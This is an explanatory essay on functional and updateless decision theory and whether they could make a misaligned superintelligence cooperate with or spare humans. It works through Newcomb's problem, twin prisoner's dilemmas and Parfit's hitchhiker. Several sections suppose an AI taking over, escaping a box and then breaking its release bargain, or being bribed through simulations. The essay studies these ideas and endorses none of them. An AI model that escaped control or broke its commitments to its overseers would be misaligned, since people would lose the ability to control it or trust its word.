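# Functional decision theory and the case for cooperation between humans and misaligned AI

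## What is the hope that decision theory will make a misaligned AI cooperate?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given its beliefs and goals. Some people who worry about advanced AI find hope in it. If humanity builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and its goals turn out to be alien to human ones, it could probably take everything. They think it might still leave humanity something, because advanced reasoners cooperate with one another even when nobody can enforce a promise. Will Eden suggested in a tweet that an AI that cared only about paperclips might leave humans a few stars or galaxies on game-theoretic grounds. In 2022, Nate Soares, a researcher who helped develop functional decision theory, cited that tweet as an example of a mistake he kept encountering.

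A misaligned AI, in this debate, is one whose goals give no weight, or the wrong weight, to what humans value. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, which values only the number of paperclips. It would treat people, their cities and the planet as material for paperclips, without any malice toward humans. Hardly anyone expects literal paperclips; they stand for whatever odd goal training might produce. A paperclip maximiser places no value on people, so if it spares anyone, the reason must lie in how it makes decisions.

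This hope correctly assumes that an agent's goals are separate from its decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a decision procedure as a set of rules that turns beliefs and goals into an action. A machine that wants paperclips could be changed to want staples without changing those rules. If the rules were changed instead, the machine would act differently in some situations while still wanting paperclips. So a machine could reason superbly about when to cooperate and still have goals that are terrible for everyone else. It would cooperate where it expected to get more paperclips that way, so its cooperation would be no sign of goodwill. Soares insists on this point, and the hope does not require goodwill.

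### The prisoner's dilemma

Arguments about cooperation usually start from the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a story in which the police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor makes both the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. Each cares far more about their own freedom than about the other's. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the accomplice, not the police), and confessing counts as defecting.

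The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists names for the four possible payoffs. A lone defector gets the "temptation", two cooperators each get the "reward", two defectors each get the "punishment", and a lone cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff. Only the ranking of these payoffs matters for the basic dilemma. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, for example, uses the common values 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

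| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The one-shot game, which the players play only once, is the version relevant to AI. Much everyday cooperation depends on people expecting to meet again, because they can then punish a defection. Humans would have no later chance to punish a superintelligence that took over.

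The numbers measure whatever a player cares about, which for a paperclip maximiser is paperclips. The players face a dilemma only if their goals conflict, as those of a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser easily could. Two machines that both want as many paperclips as possible in the universe, no matter who makes them, are not in a dilemma.

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects. In the one-shot game she cannot affect the other player's move, so she treats it as fixed but unknown. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* on average and defecting is worth 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, which is positive for any *q*, so she can decide to defect without knowing anything about the other player.

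A CDT agent will defect even if she knows that the other player is an exact copy of herself. Philosophers call this case the twin prisoner's dilemma. The two players reason in the same way, both know it, and they have no contact. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating with a twin is "auspicious but not efficacious", because it is an excellent sign that the twin is cooperating too but does not cause the twin to cooperate. So the agent defects, her twin defects by the same reasoning, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3.

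An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Suppose she faces an exact copy of herself. If she learned she had cooperated, she would also learn that her copy had, and the payoff would be 3. If she learned she had defected, the payoff would be 1. She therefore cooperates. The outcomes worth 5 and 0 don't affect her decision, because they occur only when the two choose differently, which exact copies never do.

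Both agents multiply payoffs by probabilities and choose the action with the larger sum, but they differ in how they treat the probability that the twin cooperates. The EDT agent lets it vary with her own choice, because her choice is evidence of what her twin will choose. The CDT agent uses the same probability for both of her options, because her choice doesn't cause her twin's.

### Newcomb's problem

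The same split appears in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle with only one player that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor, who has since left, put the million in the opaque box if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box.

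| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes because her choice can't change what is in the opaque one, and taking the other as well gives her an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box because she calculates the expected value of each option conditional on her choosing it. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares use, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

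The predictor does not have to be nearly that accurate. With these payoffs, EDT favors taking one box as long as she is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. But her action must depend at least a little on what the agent will do. If she tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the opaque box, the EDT agent takes both boxes, as the CDT agent does. When people apply this problem to AI, they argue about this dependence, or sensitivity.

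David Lewis, Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed in the late 1970s that each player in the twin prisoner's dilemma faces a Newcomb problem, with the twin's move in place of the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares gave their twin dilemma payoffs that match those in Newcomb's problem: $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation, $1,000 each for mutual defection, $1,001,000 for a lone defector and nothing for a lone cooperator. The link considerably widens the range of cases where the argument for cooperation could apply, because someone may be able to predict an AI that has no twin.

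Defenders of CDT reply that the agent's poor winnings don't refute the theory, because Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They hold that a rational person facing the boxes should still take both. They can also grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself before the predictor arrived would therefore have a reason to become an agent that takes one box.

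EDT also has a well-known difficulty, the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion gives people both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer. An EDT agent (at least on the simple form of the theory) refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. She gives up a pleasure and gains nothing, since her choice doesn't affect whether she has it. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an agent that would cooperate with its twin and take one box, but would also smoke. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that has the best results everywhere that output matters. The output matters in the twin's cell and in the predictor's model of the agent, but it has no effect on whether the agent has a lesion. FDT and its close relative, updateless decision theory (UDT), belong to a family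 that their advocates call logical decision theories (LDT). People who hope that decision theory will make a misaligned AI cooperate generally assume that a superintelligence would follow a theory in that family.

### Who holds up the other end of the deal

Thompson (2025) argues that a misaligned AI could hold back for ordinary economic reasons. If people can flee to a rival superintelligence, competition limits how badly any one of them can treat its humans. A superintelligence without rivals has a stake in what humans will produce in the future, and even one with no long-term stake may prefer to trade if humans can withhold their future output. In each case humans have something the AI will want later, so even a CDT agent could have reason to show restraint. The decision-theoretic hope is meant to cover the harder case, in which the AI is in control and the humans it faces have nothing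 more to offer.

People often conflate several versions of this hope, which differ in who is supposed to be dealing with the AI and in how much is required of it.

In the bargain version, humans still hold the AI on an isolated computer, called a box, and must decide whether to let it out. It can't make paperclips while it is locked in, so its captors can offer it release in exchange for resources. They will release it if and only if it would afterwards hand over a share, usually half, of the reachable resources, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use. This resembles Newcomb's problem with humans as the predictor. Releasing the AI corresponds to filling the opaque box, and handing over the share corresponds to leaving the $1,000 on the table. The likeness is imperfect because Newcomb's agent cannot see into the opaque box, whereas an AI deciding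 whether to hand over the share already knows that it is free. A CDT agent would break its word once free, but an LDT agent might keep it if its release really did depend on whether it would hand over the share.

*Logical Decision Theories* (Noosphere89, 2022), a short forum post replying to Soares, defends this version. Noosphere89 puts the chance that the first human-level AI will improve itself so fast that people lose all understanding of it at 2 to 3 percent. The post also relies on progress in eliciting latent knowledge, the research problem of getting a model to reveal the information it has, to stop an AI from fooling humans into a deal it will not keep. Soares answers that people could not tell an AI that would keep a deal from one that would not, so keeping it would gain the AI nothing.

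The correlation version doesn't need the box and is modeled on the twin dilemma. Humanity moves first by building the AI, and the AI moves later, when it decides what to do with its makers. Perhaps humans and machines reason about such dilemmas in related ways, so that the two moves are logically correlated, meaning that they depend on each other because they come from the same or related computations, though neither causes the other. An AI that took the correlation seriously would have to treat its decision to betray as linked to whether people had taken the risk of building it. Eden's tweet probably belongs here, since it appeals to game theory alone and mentions neither a captive AI nor anyone who would reward it. Soares objects that humans who would build the AI in any case are no better placed than a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and that an LDT agent defects against such a rock.

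In the payment version, other humans reward the AI for sparing the humans it has defeated. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, many histories, called branches, exist side by side, and in some of them humanity may build an AI that shares its values. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that a civilisation that succeeds should run many simulations of societies on the verge of building AI. Whenever a misaligned AI takes over inside a simulation and leaves its humans alone, the civilisation rewards it with ten planets in the real universe. An AI that has just taken over a world cannot tell whether that world is simulated. By sparing the Earth, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is simulated.

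Put that way, the argument might persuade even a CDT agent, because inside a simulation good behaviour does cause the reward. Matolcsi still regards the scheme as equivalent to what others call acausal trade, in which parties who cannot affect or contact each other make an exchange by each acting on a prediction of the other. The scheme is also by far the most modest of the proposals, since it asks for only one planet.

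Matolcsi traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted on the SL4 message board in 2007, and also finds it in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where it is called anthropic capture. Noosphere89 defends a looser form, in which humans and misaligned AIs trade across an infinite multiverse and split it evenly because there are infinitely many of both. Soares's published case deals mostly with other proposals. When a commenter suggested compensation from successful branches, he granted that some such trade might happen, but he doubted that there would be enough survivors to provide it, or that they would think it a good use of their stars.

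## How do functional and updateless decision theory reach a choice?

The bargain with a captive AI and the appeal to correlation both assume an AI that treats its decision as determining more than its own next action. Yudkowsky and Soares turned that assumption into a rule that a machine could follow step by step if given a suitable model of the world, but nobody knows how to build such a model in general.

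Two pocket calculators illustrate the idea. They are on opposite sides of the globe, and both add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link between the displays subjunctive dependence. Ordinary causation and logical correlation are both special cases of it. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green model. An FDT agent takes subjunctive dependence into account and disregards coincidences.

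### The rule and its graph

The agent has a probability distribution *P* over ways the world might be, a graph *G* that shows what depends on what, and a record *x* of what she has observed. *V* is the value of the outcome to her, and E[*V*] is its average, weighted by probability. Her rule is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

"Argmax" means that she picks the available action *a* that makes the quantity after "argmax" largest. The "do" operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph, leaving the rest unchanged. The expression FDT(P, G, x) has two meanings here. On the left it is the action she takes. Inside the brackets it labels a node in her model that stands for the output of her decision procedure. She can have a node for that output before she knows what it is.

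An EDT agent maximises E[V | ACT = a, OBS = x], where ACT is her physical action and OBS is what she observes. She treats the action as something she has learned, so she keeps every correlation between it and the rest of the world. A CDT agent maximises E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x], so only the effects of her action change. The FDT agent also intervenes, but on the procedure that produces the action. The EDT and CDT agents update their probabilities on x, whereas the FDT agent uses x only to pick which node to set.

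In Newcomb's problem the graph has two paths from the procedure to the payoff:

decision procedure → action → payoff

decision procedure → prediction → opaque box → payoff

A CDT agent considers changing only her action, with the box's contents fixed, while an FDT agent considers changing the output of her decision procedure, which changes both her action and the prediction that determines what is in the box. Let *r* be the probability that the prediction is right. If the procedure returns "one box", she gets $1,000,000 with probability *r* and otherwise nothing, an average of 1,000,000*r*. If it returns "two boxes", she gets $1,000 with probability *r* and $1,001,000 otherwise, an average of 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*r*. Taking one box has the higher average when 2,000,000*r* exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when *r* is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for an EDT agent.

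An FDT agent, though, gives weight only to accuracy that comes through the second path. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) points out that most ways of predicting people don't involve running their reasoning. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, a predictor could beat chance by knowing only people's nationality. On the most natural reading, an FDT agent would treat this correlation as a coincidence, like the pink calculators, and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks the theory then loses much of its appeal, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Defenders of FDT can accept this result, but an AI that follows the theory may then also disregard the accuracy of people who predict its behaviour only from its track record.

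The twin prisoner's dilemma has a similar graph, with the twin's action in place of the prediction. One node determines both actions, so the FDT agent compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and she cooperates. It is harder to say how much the argument weakens when the other player is similar to her but not an exact twin.

The FDT agent has so far chosen as an EDT agent would, but the two differ in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether she does, and sends her a letter only if there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading it, or if there are termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would prove that she has no termites. The FDT agent refuses, because the output of her decision procedure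 affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is *p*, a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000*p* on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000(1 − *p*) more.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

An AI that people have let out of its box is in much the same position as the hitchhiker in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. For the agent, being left to die would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

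At the cash machine, the lift is over, so a CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent already knows she is safe, so paying would only tell her that she was $1,000 poorer. Neither pays, and both could foresee this in the desert. Neither could therefore honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there.

The FDT agent at the cash machine sets the node for what her procedure returns on reaching the city, and the driver's judgment is downstream of that node. Suppose the driver is 99% accurate both about people who will pay and about people who won't, and the agent values her life at $1,000,000. If the procedure returns "pay", she loses $1,000 with probability 0.99 and her life with probability 0.01, an average loss of $10,990. If it returns "refuse", she dies with probability 0.99, an average loss of $990,000. So she pays, even though she knows she is already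 safe.

Whether paying is better depends on how strongly the driver's decision varies with the agent's. Suppose an agent who would pay has probability *s* of being rescued, and one who would refuse has probability *t*. If rescue is worth *L* and the fare is *c*, paying is better when *s*(*L* − *c*) is greater than *tL*. The hitchhiker's fare is a thousandth of what she gains, so *t* need only be slightly smaller than *s*. But suppose an AI must hand over half the reachable resources, gets nothing while locked in, and values resources in proportion to their amount. Keeping the deal is then worthwhile only if people are more than twice as likely to release an AI that would keep it as one that would not.

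A CDT agent with enough foresight would bind herself to pay before she met the driver. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that such an agent has reason to change only how she handles future dilemmas, and would keep using CDT in any that had already begun. An AI would gain nothing by rewriting itself to repay its captors after they had already predicted whether it would.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the hitchhiker's problem is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts a million dollars in the second box if and only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An FDT agent who sees both boxes full still leaves the $1,000, because she expects that a decision procedure that took it would usually have found the second box empty. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this may be because the driver has saved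 their life, so refusing to pay feels like betrayal. If so, people's willingness to pay is poor evidence of what a paperclip maximiser would do, since it has no such feelings.

### Choosing a policy

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent chooses a policy, a plan that assigns an action to every observation she might make. She scores each policy using her prior, the probabilities she held before observing anything, and then takes the action that the best policy assigns to what she observes.

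She still responds to evidence. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He suggests that judging by the prior would have her eat avocado. Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replies that the policy "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "always eat avocado" even when judged by the prior. In ordinary cases, following the best policy leads to the same choices as updating. The two differ when what an agent would do after one observation affects what happens to her in other situations.

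In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. An agent who updates on this sees only a $100 loss from paying. A UDT agent evaluates policies by the prior, under which paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so she pays. Unlike the hitchhiker, who got her lift, she pays for a benefit that she knows she will never receive. The same reasoning would matter a great deal if an AI came to regard its own values as the result of a coin toss.

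MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, treat FDT as a combination of two ideas. One is updatelessness, which means choosing a rule for responding to observations without first conditioning on what one has observed. The other is a logical notion of causation, on which changing one's policy changes the policy of everyone who runs the same code. They then mix and match the parts:

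| Agent | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | one box | two boxes | cooperates |
| **CDT** | two boxes | two boxes | defects |
| **FDT with updating** | one box | two boxes | cooperates |
| **Updateless EDT** | one box | one box | cooperates |
| **Updateless CDT** | one box | one box | defects |
| **FDT** | one box | one box | cooperates |

Every updateless agent leaves the thousand dollars when the boxes are transparent, and every agent that updates takes it. In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, updating makes no difference, and only the two CDT agents defect. The bargain version of the hope therefore needs an updateless AI, because the AI decides whether to keep its side of the bargain when it already knows that it is free. The correlation version depends more on how the AI thinks its choice is connected to the choices of others, so an AI could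 meet the requirement for one version and not the other.

FDT and UDT agents act the same way in all these cases and in counterfactual mugging. But the formula above picks one output, for the observation at hand, while a UDT agent picks a whole policy, which gives an output for every possible observation. Suppose one copy of an agent sees the numeral 1 and another sees 2, and both win only if they press different buttons. An agent who picks one output at a time has to guess what her procedure returns for the other numeral, while one who picks a policy chooses both outputs together. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to define FDT over policies, and say that as far as they can tell, the difference matters only when there are several agents.

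The agents also evaluate their options differently. The FDT agent sets the value of a node in a graph. Dai meant UDT to be evidential, so the UDT agent conditions on its procedure returning a certain output. MacDermott and colleagues find the two theories hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition, but they think the intended notions of dependence coincide. Demski regards FDT as a deliberately vague umbrella term and UDT as the more concrete theory. He thinks the UDT agent's standard of success is clear enough, namely the highest expected value by its own prior. He limits this claim to games with one player and no uncertainty about logic, which leaves out much of what matters between humans and an AI.

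### Supposing that a computation came out differently

A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the procedure returns "cooperate", there is no possible world in which it returns "defect" for the same input, just as there is none in which 6288 and 1048 add up to anything other than 7336. Yet an FDT agent has to compare what would follow from each output. To do so, she needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different, and there is no accepted theory of which ones are true.

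The hard part of using the formula is obtaining *G*. Pearl showed how to work out a causal graph from observation and experiment, but there is no comparable method for a graph of logical dependence, so Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has one. They call finding such a method perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what she needs to know.

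Yudkowsky and Soares found that it doesn't help for the agent to ask what would happen if she used a different procedure, although that is at least possible. The predictor is predicting the procedure she actually has. To make the prediction match her choice, she must imagine the predictor acting as if that procedure had returned something else, so she still has to imagine something impossible.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, set out his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. An agent who reasons by that rule can conclude that if her procedure had returned "two boxes", the opaque box would have been both empty and full. Her probabilities would probably also become incoherent, since she would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts them. And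 if she supposes that her procedure gave a different answer to one problem, it isn't clear whether she can assume its answers to other problems stay the same. If she can't, she could end up choosing an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

MacAskill, who calls FDT a "promissory note", doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical thing is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there, the calculator is running a different algorithm, but if it means "positive", only the notation differs. On his view, a predictor's simulation counts as running the agent's algorithm under one reading of its symbols but not under another, so what an FDT agent should do is indeterminate.

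Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problem is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. People also have some ability to notice when others are predicting them and to work out what follows. In practice, these abilities may help an agent a great deal while she is still deliberating and doesn't know what she will choose. They help less if she can prove what she will do. Demski adds that EDT also runs into serious trouble when a program can prove too much about its own actions.

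They also argue that CDT agents imagine impossible things. Suppose a traveller in Damascus can stay there or pay $1,000 to go to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts perfectly, will come for her tomorrow in whichever city she is in. An FDT agent sees that she cannot escape, so she stays in Damascus and saves the money. A CDT agent treats Death's destination as independent of her own, so whichever city she expects to be in, she wishes she were in the other. Schwarz rejects the parallel, saying that a CDT agent who imagines taking one box is imagining an ordinary world in which her procedure returns "one box". *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, presented FDT with new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT.

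Logical counterfactuals may be unnecessary. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, a supposition that could be true. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It requires only ordinary statistics about how agents with various policies fare, and it seems to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. A 2018 forum post, *Decisions are not about changing the world*, recommends just listing the possible worlds with their probabilities and payoffs. That works well when the problem states how reliable the predictor is, but nobody has such figures for a superintelligence and its builders, and there are no earlier cases to collect them from.

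### Is it rational to lose on purpose?

Schwarz and MacAskill would object to FDT even if someone solved these problems, because it has agents knowingly choose the worse of two outcomes. Schwarz's example is a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and nothing like this will happen again. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane", since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

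An FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer only when refusing loses less on average. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. The blackmailer always targets an agent who would pay, but targets one who would refuse only when he wrongly expects her to pay. Refusing is therefore better if he makes that mistake less than one time in a thousand. If he makes it more often, the FDT agent pays.

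MacAskill's case, Bomb, is more extreme. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there if and only if a simulation of the agent took the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases and left a note predicting that she would take the right box. Nobody else is left in the universe. The FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. MacAskill thinks any decision theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

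Demski defends the choice. The problem's description includes the predictor's error rate, which implies other ways things could have gone, and he thinks it fair to judge the agent across all of them. By that standard, agents who would take the left box nearly always find it empty and save $100. The policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Another commenter noticed that the problem doesn't specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. If she sees none, then the real agent who sees one knows that the predictor has made an error, and a UDT agent pays the $100 like anyone else. The objection works only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

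The two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice from the agent's current situation or from before she knew what situation she would be in. Schwarz grants that, averaged over a population, selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents. But he thinks a better test is who does better in a given problem, however it arose, and he admits that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees. I think neither side has an argument that should persuade the other, though a designer choosing how to build an agent has good reason to care about the average.

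Schwarz thinks FDT agents can do worse than CDT agents even on average. He imagines an FDT agent who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents chose not to have children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his place has none and is happier. A reader objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reason this way. Schwarz replied that he meant only that the father probably made the same decision, and that he still saw no statistical sense in which the FDT agents did better.

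MacAskill and Schwarz both think they can get the benefits of cooperation without giving up CDT. MacAskill would apply CDT to characters as well as acts, so that defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others and therefore prefers to stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma. Both suggestions are sensible for humans, but Schwarz's doesn't help with a misaligned AI, because an AI that cared about people in that way would already be partly aligned.

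### Fair problems

Defenders of FDT often say that its followers win, though they don't claim this for every problem, since someone could always pay a million dollars to people who don't use FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares make the claim for "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They had found no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, but they had no precise definition of fairness.

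Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to construct, for any decision theory, a problem in which that theory loses. In the version for FDT, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box is empty if FDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows this and may take only one box. An FDT agent reasons that if her procedure returned "opaque", the opaque box would be empty, so she takes the $1,000. A CDT agent can work out that FDT agents take the transparent box, so she concludes that the opaque box holds $2,000 and takes it.

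The problem looks fair. Setting it up requires computing only what FDT permits, without examining or predicting the agent, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets the same $2,000 whatever theory they follow. Permitting both boxes would not help FDT, because the opaque box would then be empty and a rival who always took the transparent box would do at least as well.

Skalse discusses two ways to resist this argument. The first is to say that the two agents face different problems because they have different beliefs about how their own choice relates to the contents of the box. But an EDT agent and a CDT agent who know their own theories also have different beliefs when they face Newcomb's problem, so this reply would also rule out some of the comparisons that favor FDT. The second is to say that the FDT agent chose correctly, since the other output would have got her nothing. Then the rational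 choice in a situation seems to depend on which theory the agent already follows, and Skalse doubts that anyone can make good sense of this without returning to the claim that the problems differ. Yudkowsky and Soares had noticed a similar puzzle, in which someone punishes whoever acts as a copy of an FDT agent would. They wanted to compare it with a mirror-image problem aimed at CDT agents, but had no general way to construct one.

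FDT agents still do just as well with Newcomb's predictor and Parfit's driver. But these points weaken the argument that any sufficiently intelligent machine must end up with FDT because FDT agents do at least as well as all others in every fair problem. Which theory an AI adopts may depend on the one it starts with and on the problems it expects to meet.

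## How alike must two agents be before correlation favours cooperation?

An FDT agent cooperates with an exact twin because the same computation determines both moves. A superintelligence would not be humanity's twin, so the hope that correlation will lead the two to cooperate needs an argument that still works when the agents differ.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in his *Scientific American* column in 1983 that players in a prisoner's dilemma don't have to be copies of each other for cooperation to make sense, as long as they are all rational. He reasoned that the problem has one right answer, so rational players will all find it. If they know this about each other, they can ignore the cases in which they choose differently and compare only everyone cooperating with everyone defecting, and everyone cooperating is better. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

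Douglas Hofstadter ran a prisoner's dilemma by mail with 20 friends. Each friend chose to cooperate or defect without consulting the others, and that single choice applied against each of the other 19. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43 and each cooperator earned 5 × $3 = $15. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned 19 × $3 = $57.

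These numbers show how risky it is to assume that other people reason as Hofstadter did, though they don't refute his argument, which was about players who all do. If one of the six cooperators had defected and everyone else had chosen as they did, she would have collected $39. Whether she was right to cooperate depends on how much her own choice should have changed her estimate of the others' choices, and Hofstadter's argument allows only for a complete change.

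### The threshold for partial likeness

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability *p* if the agent cooperates and with probability *q* if the agent defects. For an EDT agent, these are ordinary conditional probabilities. An FDT agent estimates them by supposing that her decision procedure outputs "cooperate" for *p* and "defect" for *q*, but nobody has worked out how she should do this when the other player is only a near-copy. A CDT agent always treats *p* and *q* as equal.

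With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 3*p* on average and defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*, so cooperating is better when 3*p* > 1 + 4*q*. If the other player is equally likely to match either choice, then *q* = 1 − *p*, and *p* has to be above 5/7, or about 71 percent. That is much higher than the 50.05 percent needed in Newcomb's problem, where the agent gave up only $1,000 for a chance at $1,000,000.

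The value of *q* matters in its own right. Since 3*p* can't exceed 3, no degree of likeness justifies cooperating once *q* reaches one half. At that point, the agent does better to exploit someone who would probably cooperate anyway. One of Hofstadter's friends who guessed that 30 percent of the others would cooperate even if she defected should have cooperated only if she expected more than 73 percent to cooperate if she did.

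The agent may find it easier to estimate how likely the other player is to be a twin. Let *r* be the probability that the two players run the same computation, and let *s* be the probability that a non-twin cooperates, whatever the agent does. Then *p* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*s* and *q* = (1 − *r*)*s*, and cooperating is better when *r* exceeds (1 + *s*)/(3 + *s*). This threshold is one third if non-twins always defect and rises to one half if they always cooperate. So the agent can have reason to cooperate even when she is fairly unsure that she is facing a twin.

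The condition is simpler when each player can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. Let *p* be the probability that the other player pays if the agent does, and *q* the probability that they pay if the agent doesn't. An agent who pays expects *pb* − *c*, and one who doesn't expects *qb*, so paying is better when (*p* − *q*)*b* is greater than *c*. Only the difference between *p* and *q* matters, and it measures the agent's influence over the other player, in a sense that doesn't require causation. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives an example in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. If Alice thinks Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to pay if she does, she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by paying.

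Much weaker influence over each player is enough when there are many other players. In a simplified version of Hofstadter's game, each player either cooperates, which gives each of the 19 others $2, or defects and receives $5. Cooperating then pays more if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5, or about 13 percentage points per player. With 1,000 other players, the threshold falls to a quarter of a percentage point each.

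### The same theory can give different decisions

Two agents who follow the same decision theory needn't make the same decision. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) describes a decision procedure as a function that takes in a description of the problem, including what the agent knows about the other players, and returns an action. The function returns the same output for the same input, whichever agent runs it, but two agents in the same game may have different inputs. Suppose Ann and Beth both follow FDT, but Beth mistakenly thinks Ann follows CDT. Beth will defect because she expects Ann to defect whatever Beth does. If Ann knows about Beth's mistake, she will defect too.

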